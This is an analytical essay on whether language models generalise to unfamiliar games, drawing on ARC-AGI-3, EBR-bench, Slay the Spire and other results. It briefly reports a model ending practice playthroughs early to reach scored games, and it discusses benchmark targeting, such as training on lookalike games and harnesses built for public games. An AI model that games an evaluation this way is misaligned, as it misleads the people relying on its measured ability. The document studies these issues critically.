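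Programs built for Slay the Spire show how much targeted training can achieve. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes an engine that began with almost no knowledge of the original game and learned by playing about 13.8 million games in roughly a month on one desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest setting with one character. Chen and colleagues did something similar for the sequel with AlphaDefect, training a separate network for each of six characters on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. At about 800 decisions a run, that is 1.6 to 8.4 million runs.

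| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best general language model in SpireClimb | 20% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 35% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Program built for that game | 90% (Amber Eye, one character) | 62–77% (AlphaDefect), or 68–80% when it also searches ahead |
| Top human players (estimates) | about 85% | about 95% |

The test conditions differed, mainly in what each player could see. Astra had to read the screen, whereas AlphaDefect received every card and enemy as structured data, along with calculations such as the damage each card would do. When the researchers removed the identities of cards, relics and enemies from the data, one of the networks didn't win a single run. When they removed only the calculations, its win rate fell by 8.3 percentage points. So part of the gap between Astra and AlphaDefect comes from the difference in harness.

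These programs show that machine learning can master the game, so a language model's low score there doesn't reflect a limit on AI in general. But they don't show that the same training would work for a language model, or that it would be cheap. At 2.2 hours a game, Astra would need about 3,500 years to play Amber Eye's 13.8 million games, though many copies could play at once. A language model might need far fewer games, because it can read the cards and already knows a lot about strategy. Even then, a company would have to decide that the result was worth the cost.

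### Why investment weakens both sides

Developers' neglect of games weakens the case for a limit on scaling. If a company puts most of its effort into code, its models' scores at a card game may stay flat for years, even though the same architecture could play well after suitable training. This gives some support to the weak claim, which is that each new field needs its own training.

Targeted training weakens the other side's case in the same way. If a company trains its next model on Slay the Spire and the win rate goes from 20% to 80%, the model may not have improved at anything else. AlphaDefect is an extreme example, as it beats Astra at the sequel but can't do anything else. Someone who saw only their win rates might conclude that AlphaDefect was the more generally capable system.

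This problem gets worse once a benchmark becomes well known, because a high score is then good publicity and companies have a reason to train for it. Scores then depend more on that training and less on general ability. SpireClimb's first results came before the benchmark was well known, so they are more informative than later ones will be. Even without deliberate training, a popular game becomes more familiar to models over time. A market research firm estimated that the sequel had sold about 7.9 million copies on Steam by November 2026.

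The investment explanation can fit any result, much like the claim that an ability will emerge later. Its defenders can explain flat scores by saying that companies didn't try to improve them, and rising scores by saying that they did. Testing the explanation requires a record of what each company trained on, or games that no company could have trained on.

The private text adventure comes close to the second condition. Its maker worried that models might have seen existing dungeons and built a custom one, so targeted training on that game probably doesn't explain Claude Opus 5's success. Broader training may have helped. derekjames noticed that newer models were less likely to keep repeating actions that got them nowhere, and wasn't sure whether AI companies had used reinforcement learning to stop this. If they had, they would have removed a habit that hurts models in almost any long task,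 including office work that customers pay for. The improvement in the game would then be a case of transfer, which a company could have caused without thinking about games.

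## ARC-AGI-3: newly invented games under different test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is the same kind of test as the private text adventure, but it has 110 games instead of one. The ARC Prize Foundation invented the games and keeps them private. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5%, and in September another scored 99.9%. We can't attribute the whole rise to better generalisation, because the harness also changed and the training may have changed too.

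### The games

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the board changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes represent or how to win. In its prompt, the foundation tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

One public game, FT09, shows the player a board of coloured tiles. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* explains that clicking changes a tile's colour, and that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. In later levels, some controls change several tiles together. The player has to work out these rules by clicking and watching what happens.

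According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games rely only on basic ideas, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. This design removes some of the advantage people have in commercial games, though people have still had more practice with gravity than language models have.

The foundation divided the games into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. It tests companies' models on the semi-private set over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the fully private set for a competition. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the private ones, so scores on different sets are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public set and about 1.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

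### Human testers and the scoring rule

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Testers had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of its ten testers completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the public set. The foundation also revised or dropped games that people found too hard, so the benchmark is not a fair sample of all possible new games.

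The score depends on how many actions the model uses. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among testers who completed that level. In the technical report's example, a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, so the model earns (10/100)² = 1%. In an official test the model would earn nothing for that level, because the foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, here 50 actions.

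Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose that the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and that a model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 0.1125

The model has completed three of the five levels but scores only 11%. If it had completed all five with twice the baseline number of actions, it would have scored 25%. A model that completed the first level of one in three games at the same speed, and nothing else, would score about 0.6% overall, so early progress is hard to see in the score.

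A model can also infer a game's rules correctly and still score badly. *Schema* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the effects of its actions. When the researchers removed the planning tool, the model's program still passed all 252 checks on how the game worked, but the agent needed 233 actions for a level that the full system completed in 65. If the human baseline had been 65 actions, the slower run would have earned about 8% for the level.

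### The scores from March to December

All the scores in the table below are for the semi-private set. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter uses the company's own way of managing long conversations, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts older material.

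| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1 | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5 | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
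| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Scores barely moved at first. The May results, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, were no better than the best in March. Recordings of the games showed signs of progress before the scores did. Opus 4.8's score of 1.5% could easily be mistaken for little improvement, but it cleared three levels of a game called dc22. It then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five theories that contradicted one another. Opus 4.7 had never got far enough to fail in this way.

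The first large jumps in scores came in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it played four of them at or above the human level, and ARC Prize credited its lead to stronger logical reasoning. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives scores for both harnesses, and Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one, more than ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

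The foundation announced separate results for its competition on December 4. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for an agent that scores 100%. Winning entries have to be open source and able to run offline, so competitors couldn't use the leading commercial models. The unclaimed prize is therefore not evidence of limits in those models.

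### OpenAI's July experiment

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. They looked through its attempts and saw that it thought for a long time about each move but made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes on them, but not the plans and inferences that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness cut off the oldest part. In a long game, Sol could lose the moves that had shown it what the controls did.

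OpenAI built another version of the harness with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning in the conversation, and Sol then spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. The other used compaction instead of cutting off old moves, which better preserved what Sol had learned.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

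The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point difference is an elicitation gap. The first score largely measured how well Sol could play without access to its earlier reasoning, rather than how well it could generalise. We don't know how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published only their combined effect. The company had an interest in a higher score, but anyone can repeat the test on the public games.

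The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. The public games are easier, so Sol's higher score does not show that it was better than Opus 5.

### Which settings are fair?

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, responded that he rules out any harness that someone built for this benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. Different companies' models would then run under different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue" but considers acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

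The foundation had good reason to be wary of specially built harnesses. Researchers it hired had built some using only three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without it. So the model could read the board and choose good moves once it had the right strategy, but the harness did not help on every new game.

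Scores on the public games are especially easy to raise this way because harness designers could study those games first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists harnesses that reached 99% to 100% on them in July, when the best official score on the semi-private set was 30.2%. The foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves.

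OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no information about any game. They also bring the test closer to what people experienced. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* notes that people and models received the same information before they played. Without retained reasoning, however, Sol could not remember why it had made its last move, as a person could. The score with retained reasoning is therefore better evidence of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game.

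The foundation still has a reason to keep the standard harness, which lets it compare companies' models under the same conditions. It also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only that harness. Since September it has published both scores.

### How much of the rise came from the model?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it compared the new model's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. A commenter in *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum thread started by kibae, quotes an estimate for Sol from OpenAI's chart that we can use to separate the effect of the new model from that of the adapter.

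| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Switching from the standard harness to the other one adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra adds about 55 points with the standard harness and 70 with the other. Most of the rise remains when we hold the harness fixed, so a memory handicap can't explain all of it.

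Part of Astra's 55-point gain may still come from its better notes, because a model that writes better notes loses less when the harness discards its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra's notes stood out for their precision. For each game, Astra invented a kind of algebraic shorthand that could record the positions of the controls or a sequence of planned moves in a short line.

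The results for different amounts of reasoning also suggest that memory was a serious obstacle. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting, 17.5% at its low setting and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning off. Surprisingly, low reasoning did worse than none with the standard harness, possibly because Astra reasoned in its visible replies when reasoning was off, and the standard harness does pass those on. Nobody has tested this explanation.

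At its maximum setting with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, and by that definition this result is stronger evidence of intelligence than a high score in mathematics. However, the measure does not include the cost of running the model. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

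### Models that write their own harnesses

If a harness matters this much, a capable model might write its own and improve it with experience. Jens Lehmann and Sahar Vahdati tested this on the 25 public games in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*

The researchers ran nine combinations of model and reasoning setting three times each, for 27 attempts. In each attempt, the model first wrote a complete harness and played five development games through it. It then received its code, a record of its play, the scores and the costs, and could rewrite anything. It did this twice, with no human help. The researchers tested all three versions from every attempt on the five development games and on twenty held-out games, whose results the model never saw. This made 81 harnesses and 2,025 evaluations.

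After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from -1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be useful or zero. Scores rose in 15 attempts and fell in 12. In one attempt, Sol changed how its harness managed memory and actions, and its held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6. In another, Sol's changes saved a lot of money, but the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0.

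The models never chose to keep an earlier version. When the researchers instead picked the version that did best on the development games, the average held-out gain was 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

The models improved more on the five games they practised on than on the other twenty, by 5.62 points (interval 1.78 to 9.77). The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the gain on the held-out games. This fits the weak claim, on a small scale, but two revisions are very few, and some models had little room to improve. Astra's own harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, so a strong enough model didn't need a human to design its harness. Opus 5 averaged about 40 on the held-out games with its own final harnesses, but it reached 100 on every public game with a harness that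 people had steered.

"Held-out" here means only that the model got no feedback from those games while revising its code. All 25 games were public, and the researchers acknowledge that some models' training data may have included them.

### Did companies train on similar games?

OpenAI has trained on material from this series of tests before. Chollet wrote in a December 2024 post, quoted by Willison (2024), that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on the public training set of the first ARC benchmark. The set was meant for training, and o3 then scored 75.7% on semi-private puzzles. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* reports that people at OpenAI denied having fine-tuned o3 for the test. Both statements can be true if OpenAI included the puzzles in o3's general training without making a special version for the test, which is how the post interprets the denial.

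In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that the changes to two harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". Neither the footnote nor the foundation's analysis of the result establishes whether Astra was trained on similar games.

The foundation's policy is to discount scores that come from targeting the benchmark, including by training on large numbers of artificial lookalike games, but only "to the extent possible". It can refuse to list a specially built harness, but it has no comparable way to inspect a company's training data. Its main protection is that the private games differ from the public ones.

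The competition gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. Its entrants prepare openly for ARC-AGI-3, and the winner still scored 72.56% on games it had never seen. Tufa Labs had also won a prize in June, for what ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Preparation for this type of game can evidently carry over to the private games, even in systems much weaker than Astra. A company that trained a leading model on similar games might gain at least as much.

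*Schema* notes in September that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release still scored no more than 30% with the official harness. Their training text could not have included discussion of the full set of public games. But the foundation had released three games for a preview competition in July 2025, so a company could have copied the format well before March 2026. A cutoff for training text also doesn't rule out later reinforcement learning on invented games.

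### What the rise is worth as evidence

We can see how much the uncertainty about training matters by returning to the earlier example with invented numbers. There, belief in the weak claim stood at 0.60 after the flat scores, and a rise without targeted training had a probability of 0.05 if the claim was true and 0.4 if it was false. Now suppose that targeted training would produce a rise with probability 0.8 in either case, and that there is a 50% chance that the company did such training:

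P(rise | weak claim true) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.425

P(rise | weak claim false) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

P(weak claim | rise) = (0.60 × 0.425) / (0.60 × 0.425 + 0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.52

Belief falls only from 0.60 to 0.52. If the chance of targeted training were 10%, belief would fall to 0.30. So how likely a reader thinks it is that OpenAI used targeted training matters more here than whether Astra scored 63% or 99.9%.

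Training on lookalikes may not be the whole explanation. Over the same months, models also made large gains in Slay the Spire and in a private text adventure, neither of which looks anything like a coloured grid. By December, models from three companies had also scored about 50% or more on the standard harness. For lookalike training to explain all of these scores, all three companies would have had to do it. That is quite possible, since the benchmark was famous and they all wanted to do well on it.

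These results count more against the strong claim than the weak one, because language models now finish nearly all of these games, with fewer actions than a typical successful person. Defenders of the strong claim can reply that training on similar games made these ones familiar, but they would have to show that such training happened. They could also say that the games are too simple to count. The foundation calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but accepts that its games are narrow. Their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal for the player to discover, unlike most problems outside a game.

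## Repeated play of the same unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model works out a new game, but not whether the model would play it better the tenth time. People usually improve with practice. Kaj Sotala suspected that language models learn little once they are running, and researchers can test this by having a model play the same game many times.

### A long game that few people have written about

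In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and tries to complete missions. The game suited Epoch AI because it is obscure and takes hours to play, whereas models could already solve many short puzzles. The player has to build a good deck of cards before the game and then use it well in every round. The game involves very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a low score.

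A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days. EBR-bench, the test built on the game, covers only the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. In that time, a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, such as completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering notable events. The model isn't told the objectives and has to discover them.

In the original version of the test, a model played the five days 10 or 30 times in a row. Only the last two of 10 playthroughs, or the last six of 30, counted. The model knew this, so it could use the earlier ones to experiment. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map. It could also take notes, which were essential because compaction happened several times within a single playthrough.

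### The flat scores of July 2026

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve over 30 playthroughs, and all three stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had achieved. But Epoch AI guessed that the models did better than many newcomers would on their first attempt, which it estimated at between 0 and 8 objectives, mostly towards the lower end.

The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, the game's version of damage. Players who suffer fatigue lose cards from the top of their deck, which leaves them with fewer options and less time, because the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert deals with threats first, using few resources, and then pursues an objective. The models often pursued the objective immediately and took avoidable fatigue.

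| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per in-game day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The two models were about halfway between random play and the expert on fatigue, but only a quarter of the way on the number of rounds they got. The number of rounds matters more for the score, because over five days the expert had about 75 rounds in which to pursue objectives and the models had about 38.

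Fatigue, a finer measure than the number of objectives, showed no lasting improvement either. Gemini's fatigue fell sharply in playthroughs 21 to 24 only because the model was ending its practice games as quickly as possible to reach the games that counted.

The models also experimented very little with their decks. Players choose a background, a specialty and a role, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 broad types of deck. The best deck may allow a score twice as high as the worst, yet each model used its most-used type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Newer models did not experiment more, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

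An invented example shows how much this could lower a score. Suppose that the highest achievable score is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 objectives, depending on the deck. A player who picks one deck at random can expect a maximum of 15. A player who tries eight and keeps the best can expect about 19, if one game with each is enough to identify the best. In practice it often isn't, because luck and mistakes also affect the score. A model that learns little from each game therefore gains less from trying new decks.

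### Advice that the models did not use

Epoch AI tested whether the models only lacked good strategies by giving them a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest because the guide was close to an answer key. If the models had only lacked good strategies, the guide should have closed most of the gap with the expert, so they seem to have had trouble applying the advice as well.

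But the first guide may also have been hard to apply. In late July, Epoch AI replaced it with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow to score well. This guide raised scores more than the first had. The models evidently did better with explicit instructions than with general advice, so they had earlier failed partly because they did not turn the advice into a plan.

In July, Epoch AI took its results as evidence that models are limited by their training distributions. This was a reasonable interpretation of the low scores, but the lack of improvement with practice adds little support for it, because a model that can't learn from its own notes would also fail to improve at a familiar game. To link the lack of improvement to unfamiliarity, Epoch AI would have had to show that the same models improved with practice at a familiar game of similar length and difficulty.

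The harness was another possible cause. Epoch AI briefly tried letting the models run code, and also tried Claude Code and Codex, the agent software made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither change made a significant difference, but Epoch AI acknowledged that a better harness might still exist.

### Changes to the harness and an outside audit

The launch results came from only one to three runs of each model. On 27 July, Epoch AI increased this to at least ten runs and began counting the better of the last two playthroughs instead of an average. It also let the conversation grow to up to about 90% of each model's maximum context before compaction, instead of 250,000 tokens.

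This last change was meant to help, but it made some models worse in further tests. The table shows how much each model's score changed when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of at the higher limit.

| Model | Change in score (percentage points) | Approximate change in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
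| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

For GPT-5.5, the compaction setting mattered about as much as the first strategy guide had. As with retained reasoning in ARC-AGI-3, part of a model's apparent ability came from how the harness handled its memory. But the launch tests had already used the lower limit, which worked better for GPT-5.5, so a bad compaction setting doesn't explain its flat scores in July.

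For a while, Epoch AI ran each model at both limits and reported the better score. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable setting, but it raises scores slightly, because the higher of two noisy results tends to be too high. In September, Epoch AI returned to a limit of 250,000 tokens for all models except the Claude Fable series, the only ones that clearly benefited from a higher one.

Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the original version of the test under contract from Epoch AI. It praised the benchmark as a game but was more critical of it as a measure of learning. It concluded that the test "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup did not bring out the models' full ability. The models often left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making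 the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them many more playthroughs.

Epoch AI agreed that its test probably understates how much models can learn, but it declined these suggestions. It considers keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference and cost a lot.

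Epoch AI's choice makes sense for predicting how a model will do in a job where nobody organises its notes. But to judge the strong claim, we need to know what models could learn with good support. July's flat scores are therefore weaker evidence for that claim than they would be if the auditors had found nothing to improve.

### The learning score

To separate learning within a run from a higher starting level, Epoch AI introduced a learning score:

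learning score = best of two scored playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

The second number comes from a separate run in which the model has only two playthroughs and is told to score as highly as possible from the start. The first two games of a long run would be a poor substitute, because they don't count and the model may be using them to experiment.

Suppose a model plays eight practice games and then achieves 9 and 12 objectives in its two scored games, for a result of 12. In a separate run without practice, it achieves 6 and 7, for a result of 7. The learning score is 12 − 7 = 5 objectives. Epoch AI repeats such runs several times because luck could easily raise or lower the score from a single pair of runs.

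Four invented models show how the learning score can differ from the leaderboard score, which is the result after practice.

| Model | Without practice | After practice | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 18 | 20 | 2 |

If A is last year's model and B is this year's, the leaderboard shows rapid progress even though neither model learns anything from practice. Model C learns the most but still ranks below B. Model D is the best player and has a low learning score, but it had only three objectives left to gain and gained two. Similarly, win rates in Slay the Spire don't show whether a model would win more often after practice.

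The learning score is useful in the dispute about generalisation because subtracting one run from the other cancels out most of the effect of prior knowledge. A model that has read about Earthborne Rangers, or been trained on it, has that knowledge in both runs. Targeted training might even lower the learning score by leaving the model less to discover. A clearly positive score therefore means that the model gained skill from its own experience of the game, which is what the weak claim leads us to doubt.

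Developers could still raise the score by training models on other tasks to take good notes and learn from repeated attempts. But if that training helped with Earthborne Rangers, the skills would have transferred to an unfamiliar game.

The score also misses some learning. A model that works out everything important during its first game can use it in the second, so its result without practice will already be high. The learning score measures only the additional benefit of eight more games, so a very fast learner could score zero.

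The learning score is also noisy because it is the difference between two uncertain averages. Suppose a model's result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, and the testers do five runs with practice and five without. The standard error of the learning score is 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 objectives. A score of 2 or 3 could easily be due to luck, while a score of 5 would be harder to explain that way. The standard deviation is invented, but Epoch AI has used five runs for its larger experiments since September.

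### How people did

Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI had people play the same version of the game. It recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, but left two who dropped out early out of the published results. The other 13 could play up to 10 times through a text-based website, with information as close as possible to what the models had. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for achieving at least 10 objectives, which Epoch AI described as "better than AI", and another 25% for achieving at least 15.

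This is a much better baseline than the memories of a single expert, but it doesn't represent people in general. Some participants already had experience with Earthborne Rangers. If the two who dropped out were struggling, leaving them out also made the average too high.

People's learning scores aren't strictly comparable with those of models. People can't forget the game and start again without practice, so Epoch AI compared each person's scored playthroughs with their first two. Participants knew that those first two games didn't count, and if they tried less hard in them, their improvement would look larger than it was. Epoch AI read their game records and found no sign that anyone had treated the early games as throwaways. But even beginners who try hard may score lower at first because they spend time exploring instead of pursuing objectives.

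### GPT-6 Astra's card

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to a summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It did so by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue management and careful travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had discovered how much it could do.

Epoch AI then banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It accepted that Astra's approach was legitimate, and the best human player had also used it. But it wanted to measure whether models could learn the game as a whole, not whether they could find "one weird trick".

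The ban makes the test better at measuring what Epoch AI intended, but the earlier result still counts against the strong claim. In an obscure game, Astra found a winning strategy that other models had missed and that only the best human player is known to have used. It is less clear whether Astra learned this from practice. Its success came from good reasoning about the rules if it understood the card's power when it first read the card database, but was an unusually good example of learning within a run if it discovered that power through play.

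Changing the rules after a model succeeds can also make old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch AI tested several other leading models with the card banned and found no significant effect on their scores. It also replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results under the new rule. Astra's published score comes from a run without the card, so the rise in average play above the median person's doesn't depend on the card.

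### From no learning to several objectives

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI attributed this to the models' poor notes. Such notes can do harm as well as fail to help, because a model that writes down a wrong conclusion after its second game may follow it in the next eight.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 objectives in one experimental setting, while other leading models scored between 2 and 3. Epoch AI observed that more capable models tended to take better notes and have higher learning scores. Learning within a run had improved from one release to the next.

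Ou later found that AI could learn from practice on EBR-bench "almost as much as humans". Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 had already gained 5 objectives, which seems to conflict with this, but that gain came in only one of the experimental settings and may not have appeared in the others.

These results overturn the July finding that models don't improve with practice. They also make it very hard to argue that models can never learn from experience, at least in this kind of game. A defender of the weak claim can say that companies have trained recent models on long tasks that require good notes. That may well be true, but a note-taking skill that also helps with an obscure board game is fairly general.

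The evidence still comes from one game, and the public can't easily see how the improvement happened. Epoch AI has analysed the learning experiments internally since September, and the charts on its benchmark page show only scores after practice. Readers can't tell models like B in the invented example from models like C using those charts alone.

### Practice at well-known games

If models fail to learn from repeated play because a game is unfamiliar, they should learn more easily when they know the game. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested people and language-model agents on three simple games, two of them very familiar. Four in a Row is better known as Connect 4, and Othello6 is Othello on a smaller board. In the third, CircleCat, the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board.

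Each game has an obvious, greedy way to play that is often bad. In Othello6, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them without good moves later. In CircleCat, they put walls next to the cat and leave several other escape routes open. In Four in a Row, they extend or block the most visible line. The researchers measured how far players moved away from these greedy choices as they gained experience.

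One of their measures compares each move with the greedy one. A solver, a search program or a formula for how well the walls contain the cat first gives every legal move a value, V. The researchers then convert the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = e^(V(a)/τ) / (sum of e^(V/τ) over all legal moves)

Here a is a move, and τ sets how strongly the formula favours better moves. The measure is the average of P(move chosen) − P(greedy move). Suppose three moves have values of 2, 1 and 0, and τ is 1. Their values of P are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the greedy move is the worst of the three, a player who picks the best move scores about 0.58 for that decision, and a player who picks the greedy move scores 0. A second measure is how often the player finds a better move in positions where the greedy move is a serious mistake.

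The human players were 32 master's and doctoral students who reported no recent experience with the game they played. They played 709 games in total, and each completed at least 11. The table compares their first three games with their last three, using measures specific to each game.

| Game | Skill | Students who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Choosing the solver's best move | 12 of 12 |
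| Four in a Row | Playing near the centre early on | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Choosing well in critical positions | 11 of 12 |
| Othello6 | Choosing well in critical positions | 10 of 11 |
| Othello6 | Keeping more available moves than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
| CircleCat | Making the cat's shortest escape longer | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Reducing the number of exits | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Shrinking the area the cat can reach | 8 of 9 |

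If practice made no difference, each student would be about as likely to get worse as to improve. All twelve would then improve on a given measure only about once in 4,000 studies. The Othello6 result, where 7 of 11 improved, is much less convincing, since at least that many would improve by luck about 27% of the time. The researchers asked only about recent experience, so some students may have been remembering a game from childhood.

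Guo and colleagues also tested four language-model agents meant to improve by storing lessons, strategies or rules from earlier games. Each agent played 128 games in each environment, probably many more than any student played. The agents sometimes got better for a while, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared.

Win rates alone would have shown very little of this difference, and we might have concluded from them that people hardly learn either. The median student's win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0% in Othello6 and at 20% in CircleCat. Three of the agents won none of the games that the researchers compared. The fourth, EvolveR, won 10% of its first ten games in both Four in a Row and CircleCat, then none of games 66 to 75.

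Records of individual games show what went wrong for the agents. An agent called CEL began its fiftieth game of CircleCat with notes about sealing openings shared by several escape routes. It still let the cat get close to the top edge before blocking anything there, and the cat escaped. CEL added to its notes, but in the next game it again reacted too late, and the cat escaped through the same cell. In Four in a Row, CEL played a move it believed would win, but it had worked out the resulting position incorrectly and lost.

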